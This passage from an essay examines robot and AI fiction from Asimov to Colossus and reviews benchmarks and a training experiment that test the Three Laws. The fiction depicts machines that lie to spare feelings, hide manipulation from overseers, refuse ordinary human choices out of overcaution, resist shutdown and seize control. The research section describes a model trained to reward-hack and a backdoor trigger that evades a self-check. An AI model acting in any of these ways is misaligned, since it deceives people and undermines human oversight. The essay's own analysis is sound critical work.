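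The First Law is the only remaining option, so Powell walks out into the sunlight until he has gone too far to get back alive, then calls for help. A dying man creates a potential of, say, 10,000, so a difference of 10 no longer matters. The antique robot Powell has been riding responds first, breaking its rule against walking without a rider and ignoring a direct order to stop. Then Speedy comes to his senses and carries Powell into the shade. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and he is back in 42 minutes.

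The two men's lives had depended on the selenium from the start, but Donovan hadn't thought to tell Speedy. If he had, the First Law would presumably have sent the robot straight through the gas. The highest-ranking Law was working correctly, but it had no effect for hours because Speedy lacked this fact. The story gives the problem little attention, but it is arguably a worse flaw than the circling.

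### False beliefs, kind lies and a missing clause

Unlike Speedy, who knows too little, the robot in "Reason" (1941) is wrong about nearly everything and still does his job perfectly. QT-1, or "Cutie", runs a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. He refuses to believe that Powell and Donovan assembled him. He is certain that he exists because he thinks, and he reasons from there that no being can make another superior to itself. Since humans are plainly inferior to him, he concludes that his creator must be the station's energy converter, which he calls the Master. The other robots adopt his belief, and he bars the two men from the control room. They assemble a new robot in front of him to prove their case, but he replies that they only put together parts the Master had made.

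The men are still locked out when an electron storm arrives, and a slight wobble in the beam would burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. Cutie holds it steady to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond of arc, thinking he is keeping the dials where the Master wants them. He handles the beam better than any human could, so Powell decides that he is following the First Law after all, "whether he knows it or not". Donovan asks how they can trust a robot with the station if he doesn't believe in Earth, and Powell asks what difference it makes.

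Powell's explanation is shaky. Asimov added the references to the Laws when he revised the story for the book, and it is hard to see how a robot could be protecting people he regards as a "phantasm". A simpler reading is that Cutie follows the dials, and following them happens to keep people safe. As long as it does, he is safer than a human operator. If it stopped doing so, for example because the receiving station had moved, he would still follow the dials. Powell proposes training more robots in the cult after seeing Cutie handle only one storm.

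In "Liar!" (1941), the First Law fails because the robot Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm. A manufacturing accident has made him telepathic, so he can see when words will hurt someone, and he tells people what they long to hear. He tells the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and the mathematician Peter Bogert that he is about to become director. Neither is true, and both end up humiliated. Herbie obeys the First Law each time, but he looks only a few minutes ahead. Calvin takes revenge by pointing out that two of her colleagues want an answer he has worked out, and that they will be hurt if they get it from a machine and hurt if they don't get it at all. Herbie can't avoid harming them, and his mind collapses.

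In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the manufacturer weakens the First Law on purpose. Researchers at a space base work in radiation for periods too short to harm them, but robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. At the government's request, U.S. Robots secretly supplies a few robots whose First Law forbids them to injure people but lets them stand by while people come to harm. A physicist loses his temper with one of these robots and tells it to go and lose itself. The robot takes this as an order and hides among 62 others that look exactly like it.

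Calvin wants all 63 destroyed. She explains that a robot with the shortened First Law could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking the Law, because it would know it was quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight was falling, the robot would be free to let it hit him. Bogert accuses her of a Frankenstein complex. Calvin is more sympathetic to robots than anyone else in these stories, but she is right about the danger, and when she tricks the missing robot into giving itself away, it attacks her. In "Robbie" an altered First Law was mathematically impossible, but by this point in the book robots are built with one at a customer's request.

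"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) applies the First Law to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals. Four great Machines plan the world's economy, but a steelworks produces too much and a canal falls behind schedule. Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these mishaps deliberately, to slightly reduce the influence of managers who oppose them. Since the world would be worse off without the Machines, they must protect themselves in order to protect humanity. They hide this from everyone on Earth for the same reason Herbie lied to individuals, because the truth would hurt people's pride. The world's chief executive is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that the Machines make conflict avoidable "while making themselves indispensable", and nobody in the story can check whether Calvin's cheerful account of their motives is correct.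 Three years earlier, Jack Williamson had presented much the same motive as a nightmare, with his humanoids.

### Two things people say about the Laws

Asimov said in a 1986 television interview that, of the millions of words he had published, he expected only the sixty-odd words of the Three Laws to survive a century. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) recalls the interview and describes how people still turn to the Laws for guidance. InternetUA's *Закони робототехніки для ШІ* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency investor Tyler Winklevoss proposed them in September 2026 as protection against dangerous AI, and that scientists called the idea naive. One objection it lists is that an AI could break into the banking system and steal billions without physically hurting anyone.

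Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) similarly says that deepfakes and disinformation go far beyond Asimov's concern with physical harm and obedience. This isn't quite fair to Asimov, since "Liar!" is entirely about non-physical harm. But his stories make Winklevoss's position harder to defend. If "harm" means only injury, the Laws allow the bank robbery. If it includes distress and lost prospects, they lead Herbie to lie, and if it covers the good of humanity, they lead the Machines to take control. None of the stories offers a definition that is neither too narrow nor too broad. In his later novels Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which put humanity ahead of any individual. Nautilus calls it a "doomsday clause" because it let robots justify local atrocities for the greater good.

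The Laws also depend on whoever builds the robot. In "Runaround" and "Little Lost Robot", the manufacturer had changed the Laws' strength or wording, each time for a sensible commercial reason. In "Catch That Rabbit" (1944), Powell admits that nobody at U.S. Robots understands the positronic field through which a mining robot commands its six subordinates. Nautilus cites a 2009 paper in which Robin Murphy and David Woods argue that responsibility belongs with the people who design and deploy robots, and these three stories could support their argument.

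The stories are weak evidence that rules can't work, because Asimov needed a malfunction for every plot. The robots in the background, thousands of them by the end of the book, do as they are told. The failures also have different causes and remedies. A robot that lacks a fact needs better information, while a customer who orders robots with only part of the First Law needs a regulator. Neither case counts against having rules. The rules also help when things go wrong. In "Runaround", Powell can work out what is wrong with the robot Speedy because he knows the Laws, and the First Law saves his life.

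Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026), a proposal for securing real robots, says that the Laws "served primarily as a literary device". That seems right, and it counts against both claims. A good device for generating plots has to seem trustworthy but leave room for failure. Asimov didn't always use the Laws. He remarked in 1982 that "Sally", his story about self-driving cars, has no hint of them and more than a hint of menace.

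Nautilus describes two designs proposed by critics who think fixed rules are not enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would have a machine pursue only what people prefer, but remain uncertain what that is and learn it from their behaviour. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in a 2009 book on machine ethics, find serious flaws in both rules and learning and recommend combining them. The uncertainty Russell wants in a machine would have helped in "Reason", where Cutie's certainty causes the trouble.

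### Trying the Laws on real systems

For decades nobody could test the Laws, because they were written in English and robots ran on code. Now anyone can put them at the top of a language model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of questions based on pictures of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, such as to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The model judges whether the instruction breaks its rules, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters.

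The researchers also ran a harsher version, telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its rules. If the model's values are reversed, whatever it gets right should come from the rules. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports the same two tests on questions drawn from six works, including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and "Runaround".

| Rules given to the model | ASIMOV Benchmark, normal | ASIMOV Benchmark, values swapped | SciFi-Benchmark, normal | SciFi-Benchmark, values swapped |
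|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Best machine-written rules | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The Laws look useful here, especially when the model's values are reversed, but the first two rows aren't a fair comparison. Without rules, the model had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule, and the researchers say this put it at a disadvantage. The results also vary by model. On the hospital questions alone, adding the Laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. Both models are now several generations old.

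The third row shows what happened when the researchers had a language model look for cases where a Law gives the wrong answer and write an amendment. The model found, for example, that a robot surgeon couldn't operate because cutting a patient is an injury, so it added wording about minimizing harm. On the science fiction questions, one round of amendments raised the normal score by almost five points but lowered the score by nearly 26 points when the model's values were swapped. A flat ban on injury leaves little to interpret, whereas "minimize harm" requires the model to judge, and a model with inverted values will judge badly. That explanation fits the researchers' view that rules resist a corrupted model better when they are specific. The best sets of rules in the table are very specific. Each has 128 entries and about 300,000 characters, compared with 370 characters for the Three Laws.

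Adding more rules brings back the old problem of machines following orders too literally. In a live demonstration, a model working from one of these longer lists objected to someone cutting up a banana, because one of the rules was to be careful with fragile items.

*SciFi-Benchmark* also scored the fictional machines on the decisions they make in their own stories, and only 21.2% of those matched what the raters wanted. Mostly this shows that plots need bad decisions. The model also wrote the questions from memory, and got the motive of the computer in *The Terminator* wrong. Sermanet and colleagues found that the most common fault in the fiction they surveyed was a machine misreading its orders, and they conclude from the higher scores of real models that such machines don't reflect modern AI. The test can't support that conclusion, because the models only had to mark answers as good or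 bad, and a model that marks them correctly, as Herbie would have, may still do the wrong thing when it has a task to finish.

Tangermann's *Leading AI Models Are Completely Flunking the Three Laws of Robotics* criticizes models that nobody built on the Three Laws. Developers train chatbots on huge amounts of text and then on feedback, and some add principles of their own. A model that harms or disobeys someone has failed, but its failure doesn't show that the Laws would have failed too.

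One recent experiment did use the Laws in training. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) trained a small language model to cheat at coding tasks, which tends to make a model behave worse in unrelated conversations as well. During training, the model also checked its own answers against a question based on the Three Laws and learned to avoid those that failed. A larger model then graded its conduct, giving it an average of 91 out of 100 with the self-check and 85 without. The small model learned to cheat at coding equally well either way.

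Kolář then tried other questions. One added the Zeroth Law, one asked what Jesus would do, and one asked what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. The scores hardly differed, so the benefit seems to come from having the model examine its own conduct, and Asimov's wording adds little. But when someone had secretly trained a model to misbehave on a particular cue, the self-check found nothing wrong until the cue had triggered the misbehavior.

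## Machines that do harm by serving, 1946 to 1953

Most of Asimov's robots go wrong because their laws conflict or because somebody has altered them. Other magazine writers of the period imagined machines that bear no grudge but cause a disaster by succeeding at the job people gave them. The job is answering questions in Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), keeping people safe in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), and preventing murder in Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953).

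### Joe answers every question

Murray Leinster was the pen name of Will F. Jenkins, a writer who also held several patents. A repairman narrates his story *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) in slang. Every home has a "logic", a screen with keys that connects to the "tank", a large building full of recorded facts and broadcasts. The tank connects to other tanks across the country. People use their logics to watch programmes, make video calls, keep accounts and get the children's homework done. Censor circuits block unsuitable requests.

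Joe is a logic with a manufacturing variation, too small for precision gauges to detect, that gives him initiative. The Korlanovitch family leave him switched on one Sunday while they go for a drive. He explores the tank, discovers that logics could do far more than people ask of them, and sets out to make that happen. The repairman stresses that Joe "wants to work right" and isn't one of those "ambitious robots you read about" that decide to wipe out humanity.

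Until then, logics looked up facts and did calculations. Joe makes all of them give directions as well, so a user can state an aim and get a plan for achieving it. Every screen advertises the new service. Joe also disables the censor circuits because they interfere with the service.

One of the repairmen asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife. The logic asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then suggests colouring her soup with green shoe polish, which contains a poison fatal only to blonde women. Nobody knew this before, and the logic has worked it out from facts in the tank. A drunk asks how to hide his drinking from his wife and learns that a certain shampoo, taken by the teaspoon, will sober him up. He patents it and gets rich. A boy of fourteen gets plans for a counterfeiting machine. A bank president asks for fun how to rob his own bank, and the answer is so good that he shouts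 for the police. There are 54 more robberies than usual in the next 24 hours. A researcher solves a problem about vacuum tubes that his colleagues have worked on for thirty years.

All of this is the same kind of work for a logic. The repairman remarks that planning a poisoning differs only in degree from finding a cube root. The danger comes from the people asking, since Joe gives everyone the same access and supplies the knowledge they lacked to do what they wanted. As word spreads, the requests get bigger. A retired preacher asks how to cure the human race of lust and learns how to build a transmitter that would do it, but luckily forgets to ask how to pay for it. A group of men who consider themselves superior start asking about weapons.

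Joe can also violate everyone else's privacy to answer one person's question. The repairman's old girlfriend Laurine asks how to find him. He is unlisted, so Joe has logics ask people for their names, and presents this as a free secretarial service. As a demonstration, each logic shows whatever the tank holds on the person named, including debts, arrests and marital quarrels. The repairman's wife finds that she can get the same information about any neighbour by typing in their name.

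### Why nobody switches it off

The repairman begs a technician to shut down the tank. The technician replies that the tank has done the computing for every business office for years, distributes 94 per cent of broadcasts and records every business agreement. Without logics, he says, "we go back to a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". Butler and Forster described the same dependence, but Leinster's people discover it during a working day.

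Joe has an ordinary switch. On Sunday evening Mr. Korlanovitch, tired after the drive, turns him off, and the trouble stops everywhere at once. The children turn him on again the next morning. Nobody outside the apartment knows that one household's logic is involved, and the technicians keep treating the tank as the problem.

The repairman eventually realises that nothing in the tank can close relays unprompted, so a logic must be responsible. He goes to a coin-operated one and asks whether a logic could be modified to plan beyond human ability, and then where he could find one. He is afraid that Joe will be suspicious, but Joe's service answers every question, and the Korlanovitch address appears on the screen.

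The repairman replaces Joe with an ordinary logic and hides him in his cellar, because the company might reuse Joe's unusual part if he handed him in. He says he ought to take an axe to Joe. But he could use a couple of million dollars, and he might one day turn Joe on just long enough to ask how an old man can avoid staying old. The story ends on the word "maybe", with the repairman still wanting the service for himself after seeing what it does to other people.

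### The humanoids: protection before obedience

Astounding Science Fiction printed Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in July 1947 under the line "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!" Williamson's humanoids are small, black and graceful, and a single brain on the planet Wing IV controls them all. Each has the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm" on its chest, which the humanoids call the Prime Directive.

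Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* finds the same basic points in the motto as in Asimov's Three Laws, except for an explicit rule of self-preservation. The motto puts obedience before protection, but the humanoids put protection first, as Williamson gradually reveals. In the story, excerpted at length in Barnes & Noble's *The Humanoids*, Underhill is a struggling dealer in clumsy household androids. He orders a humanoid out of his kitchen, but it stays because his wife has accepted a free trial. When he asks for doorknobs so that he can get into the bathroom by himself, it tells him that human beings don't need to open doors. After he drives through a stop light, a humanoid explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

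Each refusal is polite, and the one about driving is sensible. But the humanoids consider no risk small enough to leave to the person taking it. In "Runaround", by contrast, a small danger creates only a small potential in the robot's brain. Any possibility of harm is enough for a humanoid to refuse, and almost anything worth doing carries some.

Underhill's lodger Sledge, who invented the humanoids, tells him what they did on his home planet. The humanoids banned most active sports as too dangerous and closed the laboratories because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex and kept anything lethal out of reach, since suicide was against the Prime Directive. Sledge says people became "pampered prisoners", with nothing to do that a humanoid couldn't do better.

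The humanoids treat misery medically because Sledge built the system to secure people's happiness as well as their safety, although the motto mentions only harm. Sledge discovered this when a man broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man to an operating room. When Sledge saw him again, the man was grinning foolishly, had no memory of the attack and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. They told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy. Since the humanoids treat objections to them as symptoms, a survey of the planet would find the population contented, because they would already have treated anyone who wasn't.

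Sledge then tried to change the Prime Directive. He had ordered the humanoids not to touch him, enter the place where he was or interfere with his freedom unless he asked. They obeyed until he tried to reach the crucial relays. Then they overpowered him and put him on a ship, explaining that he had become as dangerous as any other man. They still obey the order when nothing important depends on it, so they stay out of his rented rooms above Underhill's garage.

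His own discovery in physics had led to a war that wrecked Wing IV, and afterwards politicians and soldiers wanted unrestricted machines so that they could loot other planets. They might have gained control of a system that its maker could easily change, so he protected the Directive from tampering, even by himself. But this protection also made his mistake permanent. He finally tries to destroy the controlling brain from 109 light-years away with a device he is building on a kitchen table. The plan fails, and Galaxy Press reads the folded hands of the story's title and final image as showing that resistance is futile.

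### Where the story came from, and how the novel changes it

Williamson connected the story with the atomic bomb. In a 1991 interview quoted by Galaxy Press, he said he wrote it just after the war, out of a general feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences". He also traced its emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where anxious adults protected him from every danger.

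Williamson didn't conclude that people should give up machines. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), he says that "we're stuck with technology" and that the public has probably lost too much of its faith in it. He had said much the same in *Classic Jack Williamson Interview* (Truesdale, 1976). Others read the story politically. The Libertarian Futurist Society put it in its Hall of Fame in 2018, with an appreciation by Stoddard, *Robots, Liberty and the Tyranny of "Benevolence"*. That reading fits the humanoids, who abolish private business within weeks of arriving, but in both interviews Williamson talks about technology and fear rather than the state.

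The novel, *The Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949), makes a better case for the machines. One of them has spent years disguised as an officer called Major Steel. It drops the disguise in front of the president and his generals, who are facing a war that could destroy them, and offers to abolish war, poverty and toil. In return it wants open spaceports, the right to inspect military sites and, eventually, every weapon on the planet. The defence minister worries about the labour vote. When the chief of staff knocks over his glass of water, the humanoid catches it before it spills, holds it to his lips and then moves it out of his reach.

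Underhill got little in return for his loss except better meals and a bigger house. The people in the novel might get to stay alive, which makes refusal much harder to defend. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* contrasts the "chilling dystopian conclusion" of the original with the more hopeful novel. But that hope is hard to assess, because the hero, Forester, fights the humanoids for most of the book and ends up on their side only after they have had control of his mind. A reader who remembers the grinning man in the hospital bed has reason to doubt that Forester's change of heart is his own.

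### Watchbirds and the meaning of murder

In *Watchbird* (Sheckley, 1953), flying machines called watchbirds patrol towns, detect the brain waves and gland secretions of someone about to commit murder, and stop the person with an electric shock. Some killers don't give off these signals, and a simple version would prevent only about 70 per cent of murders, so the engineers add learning circuits. The watchbirds share what they learn with one another.

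Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, is uneasy about this. His chief engineer, Macintyre, teases him for imagining that the machines will become conscious and decide to rule the world. Macintyre correctly says that they have no more consciousness than a thermometer, but they do harm anyway.

Macintyre also recites the definition of murder in the circuits, which is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. Where the usual signals are missing, the watchbird must judge by this definition. At first this works. A watchbird stops a hired killer so calm that he gives off no signals, and violent crime falls by half and then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, because killing animals also fits the definition.

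The definition had always covered slaughtering cattle. But a slaughterman doing his ordinary job presumably doesn't produce a murderer's brain waves, so a watchbird that relied on those signals would have left him alone. The detector had accidentally covered less than the definition, and learning removed that limit. The watchbirds go on to protect a condemned prisoner from execution and a horse from a whip. They also kill an old man with a shock while protecting a fly from his rolled newspaper.

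The watchbirds also expand their definition of "living organism." When one factory starts turning watchbirds off, the rest infer that they are alive and stop coming in for maintenance. They then conclude that cars and radios are alive too, and forbid people to switch them off. Eventually they count the Earth as an organism and stop farmers from ploughing it. But they respond only to violent acts, so they ignore starvation. One watchbird drives a surgeon away from the operating table and stands guard while the patient dies.

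The widening definition also makes the watchbirds more violent. Because they now count so many acts as murder, they record an enormous increase in murder. Their instructions allow them to kill if everything else fails, and they take the increase as evidence that everything else has failed, so they start using lethal shocks. They can't tell from their data that they caused most of the increase by changing what they counted.

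The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* (2026) attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with absolute literal-mindedness. That explanation fits if it means that the watchbirds follow their rule literally but decide very freely what falls under it. Macintyre thinks he can fix them by adding exceptions. Gelsen answers that people would first have to know exactly what murder is and why it happens, in which case they wouldn't need watchbirds. Gelsen goes too far, since exempting surgeons doesn't require a complete theory of murder. But a list of exceptions would have to anticipate that the watchbirds would also protect a radio and the planet Earth.

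The government's remedy is the Hawk, a faster, armoured machine that hunts watchbirds. It learns more quickly than they do, and it has no restricting circuits because it was built in a hurry. Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that some living things are not made of metal and that it has to kill them too.

Gelsen had wanted to let the watchbirds wear out, which looks wise given the ending. But Macintyre expected them to last six months to a year, and by then the country would have missed its harvest. A less hurried design for the Hawk, or a way to recall the watchbirds by radio, would have been better than either waiting or releasing the Hawk as built.

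### Three different repairs

Joe's answers are accurate, and many of them do good, so working censor circuits would prevent much of the damage. His users generally get what they meant, unlike the people in the tales of magic wishes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener later used as a warning about computers. Censor circuits would not help against the humanoids, which already keep every dangerous fact from people. The humanoids need a rule that lets a person refuse protection, and the watchbirds need somebody to approve a new definition before thousands of machines act on it.

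Fixing the fault in one story can also produce the fault in another. If the Logics Company blocked every answer that might lead to harm, it would have to block chemistry and most of physics, leaving its customers under something like the humanoids' ban on laboratories.

The machines are also hard to stop for different reasons. Anyone could have unplugged Joe if they had known which logic he was. Sledge deliberately made the humanoids' brain impossible to alter. The watchbirds acquired an instinct for self-preservation on their own, by applying a rule about murder to themselves.

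### How much Leinster foresaw

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls "A Logic Named Joe" startlingly prophetic "with hindsight", and the qualification matters. The Computer History Museum notes that in 1946 a computer could take hours to set up for a single problem and that only academics and researchers used one. Leinster, who probably had little first-hand knowledge of this work, imagined the machine as a household appliance and thought through the consequences. Children would get round the filters, neighbours would look up one another's records, and society would be unable to turn its network off. He deserves more credit for these consequences than for the screen and the keyboard, because he had to reason his way to them.

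An ordinary logic in Leinster's story is closer to a terminal than to a personal computer connected to the Internet, since the tank does the computing. The museum notes that the machines run on relays, which would have been too slow, and that the real network had no central tank. The second contrast is slightly overstated, because Leinster's tanks are connected all over the country, although one company runs the service. Leinster was also not the first to imagine a worldwide network. Scanalyst's *A Logic Named Joe* quotes an 1898 Mark Twain story in which the "telelectroscope" connects to the world's telephones and lets everyone see and discuss the day's events.

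Someone who read the story in the 1990s would have thought of the web. A reader now is more likely to think of a chatbot, which composes an answer instead of fetching a document and which its developers have trained to refuse some requests. A chatbot resembles Joe's service more than a search engine does, but chatbots can make mistakes, while the logics in the story are as infallible as Leinster's repairman believes.

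## Weapons and ruling computers of the Cold War, 1953 to 1967

When Sheckley invented his watchbirds, which were armed with electric shocks, both superpowers were already working on hydrogen bombs. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own version the following August. From 1958, the US Air Force's SAGE air-defence system used large computers to collect radar reports, plot approaching aircraft and guide fighters toward them. Officers still decided whether to shoot. A bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic, but a missile would need only about half an hour. As the time to decide shrank, it became easy to imagine a government leaving the decision to a machine.

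### Weapons that design weapons

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) begins six years into a nuclear war that the Soviet Union had almost won. The American governments have fled to the Moon, and their remaining troops hide in bunkers among the ash. Then underground factories start making "claws", metal spheres with spinning blades that find living bodies by their warmth. Soldiers on the American side, who fight under the UN's name, wear a wrist tab whose radiation disables nearby claws. Within about a year the claws have nearly won the war.

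People lose control of the claws in small steps, each of which makes military sense. Technicians on the Moon keep improving the designs, and the claws learn to burrow, lie in wait and later repair themselves. They are made in automatic factories that are too dangerous for people to approach, so nobody sees the factories begin designing new models. Major Hendricks, crossing no man's land to negotiate, passes a type of robot he has never seen before and keeps walking. The soldiers who find the claws disgusting tell one another that the Russians would have built them if their own side hadn't.

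Some of the new models look human. One looks like a wounded soldier on a crutch and begs to come into the bunker. Another, called David, looks like a small boy with a teddy bear. It works even better, because soldiers take it in and try to feed it. Once inside, it opens the door to hundreds more. A David follows Hendricks for miles, refusing the food he offers, until Soviet troops shoot it and a metal wheel rolls out.

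In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the new claws have a lead lining that makes the UN soldiers' protective tabs useless. Nobody had ever given the claws a reason to prefer one side. From the beginning they hunted anything warm, including any UN soldier who lost his tab. The troops came to mistake the tabs' protection for the claws' loyalty. Once the claws can get past the tabs, they can turn on the troops without having to rebel.

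Hendricks wonders whether the claws are a new species that will succeed humanity. Rudi, a Pole conscripted by the Soviet army, insists that they are "machines with a job". The ending, in the full text at Project Gutenberg, partly supports Hendricks's view. A young woman named Tasso saves him with a small, powerful bomb, gets him to tell her how to signal the secret Moon Base, and leaves in the only escape ship. Then a line of identical Tassos comes toward him, each carrying the same kind of bomb. He realizes that a factory designed the bomb to destroy the other models of claw.

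No human had ordered that. Butler had argued that machines can't compete with one another, so people compete on their behalf. Dick's factories have no contact with people and compete directly. Hendricks finds this slightly comforting as the Tassos reach for him, because it means the machines may keep fighting one another after his own war ends.

Vanderbilt University Libraries' *Second Variety* describes the story as one of the earliest about killer machines that create their own humanlike models, and as a warning about autonomous drones. The drone reading partly reflects hindsight. The story's warning is mostly about automated factories. A claw that kills without an operator is a terrible weapon, but the UN could have stopped making it if people had still been running the factories.

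### Weapons that outlive the war

Fred Saberhagen's berserkers, which first appeared in "Fortress Ship" (*If*, January 1963), are what such weapons might become after a very long time. They are huge, self-repairing automatic warships left over from a war between two species that both died out long ago. They still cross the galaxy destroying life, as their builders ordered.

A berserker doesn't hate its victims, and learning about them doesn't change its purpose, because it doesn't reason about that purpose. Its tactics are flexible. In "Fortress Ship", people believe it chooses them with the help of random atomic decay, so that no opponent can predict its moves. The same story shows how little it understands its victims. The berserker has a beam that stops people thinking, and it tests the effect by making a lone pilot play a simplified game of draughts over the radio. The pilot has taught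 his pet animal to match the board against a set of cards and draw coloured beads to choose each move. The animal plays well enough that the berserker can't tell the man's mind has stopped working.

Dick's factories change their products, their methods and eventually their enemies, while the berserkers follow the same order to destroy life for ages. That order is the problem because it has no condition for stopping. The people who gave it presumably expected to live long enough to add one.

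### Hiding the facts, and fusing the switch

Dick returned to the subject in *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), about a computer that governs rather than fights. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the novel among many about revolts against a machine that rules more or less benignly. After a nuclear war, a world government leaves its major decisions to Vulcan 3. A popular movement wants to overthrow the system, and the government's chief official keeps all news of it from Vulcan 3 on the advice of an older computer, Vulcan 2, which expects its successor to react violently. Vulcan 3 works out that something is missing from its data, and has secretly acquired flying weapons to defend itself.

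The official is trying to control the computer by choosing what it knows. This can work on a machine that only answers questions, but it is much less reliable on one intelligent enough to govern the world, because such a machine can infer things from what the reports leave out. Withholding information also undermines the reason for having Vulcan 3, which can hardly govern well if its staff hide the most important political fact of the day. They have hidden it because they already suspect that the computer would put its own survival first.

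In Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer" (1954), engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one. Dwar Ev solders the last connection with gold and throws the switch. His colleague Dwar Reyn then asks whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. The machine replies that there is a God now. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky kills him and fuses it shut.

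Kurland, in *The computer in science fiction*, thinks "Answer" was probably the first of the many stories in which a computer becomes a god, and he retells it as a four-sentence joke. The joke leaves out the switch, which is the most useful part for anyone interested in how people lose control. Brown's engineers can turn the machine off, and one of them tries to as soon as he understands. But they have connected everything before asking the machine its first question, and they get no chance to test it again. A trial with two planets might have told them something.

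### Colossus: removing the off switch on purpose

D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, published *Colossus* in London in 1966. The novel probably shares its name with Britain's wartime Colossus machines by coincidence, since they were still secret. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* calls it the best volume of a trilogy. The novel is set in the 1990s in the United States of North America, where Charles Forbin has spent twelve years building a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control the country's nuclear missiles.

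The case for making the handover permanent rests on deterrence. A threat to retaliate prevents an attack only if the enemy believes it, and an enemy may hope to frighten, fool or kill the person who gives the order. A machine can't be frightened, and if its makers can't switch it off, the enemy gains nothing by threatening them. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the novel's assurance that "no human being can touch Colossus". The plan also depends on publicity, so the President intends to declassify the whole project at once and give diagrams and photographs to the world's press. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirized the alternative, a doomsday device that its owners had not yet announced.

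In the first chapter, which BingeBooks reprints, Forbin comes to the White House to report that Colossus is ready and tries to explain why he is worried. He gives the example of an insecticide that killed the bugs that ate the red mite but left the mite thriving. The Army had to clear thousands of acres with flame-throwers until scientists could breed enough bugs to restore the balance. The President answers that they beat the mites in the end. Forbin replies that they could withdraw the insecticide, but with Colossus "there is no way of walking back".

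The President has a strong reason not to listen, because Colossus will relieve him of what he calls "the big buck of a mega-million lives". After giving his warning, Forbin remarks that he has now passed his own buck to the President. In one conversation, responsibility for nuclear war passes from Forbin to the President and then to Colossus, and both men are relieved to be rid of it.

Forbin also says that, for the final safety check, someone on his team suggested that Colossus could inspect itself better than they could. A group at Yale studied the idea for a week and another in Boston confirmed it. Colossus then examined its own workings for three days and nights, and was satisfied about an hour before the meeting. Forbin says this almost scares him, but the President replies that a better brain is what they have been working for, and dictates the order to activate it in just over forty-eight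 hours. The self-inspection might have found a broken part, but it couldn't have shown whether a Colossus in perfect order would go on wanting what the President wanted, and nobody in the chapter proposes a test for that.

*Colossus* is the only one of the six works in which people lose control because they chose to give up the off switch. Dick's soldiers gradually abandon their factories out of fear, and Brown's engineers still have a switch to reach for. The nearest precedent is Williamson's Sledge, who sealed the humanoids' Prime Directive, but he acted alone. In *Colossus* a government gives up the switch as a matter of policy, over its own expert's objection, and announces the decision with pride.

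### Deterring the people who built it

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine. The Soviets admit this and call their machine Guardian. Colossus asks for a direct link with Guardian. Forbin is surprised, as he hadn't expected it to show initiative, but he agrees because the request seems to fit its defensive role. The two computers start with mathematics and soon exchange theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for either side to monitor. The two governments cut the link because they fear for their military secrets.

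Both machines demand that the link be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will stop the missiles until the link is working again. The leaders give in. The computers then destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. The governments had kept control of the cable, but this gave them little power over machines that controlled the missiles.

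The two computers were built for deterrence, and they now use it against their makers. Colossus won't panic or relent, and no traitor on its staff can disarm it. These qualities were meant to deter the Soviet Union, but they work just as well against the United States. Each government had spent years preparing for the other's weapons, and neither had considered that the two arsenals might be used together against them both.

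Forbin and Guardian's designer, Kupri, secretly try to take back control by gradually disabling the missiles during routine maintenance. The computers decide that Kupri is redundant and order his execution, which Soviet agents carry out. Colossus watches Forbin constantly by camera and microphone, so he pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, to get messages out. In the first chapter, Forbin had wondered how anyone could stand the guards and cameras around the President, and thought that Colossus would make nearly all of them unnecessary. When Colossus discovers the sabotage, it detonates the altered warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile as punishment.

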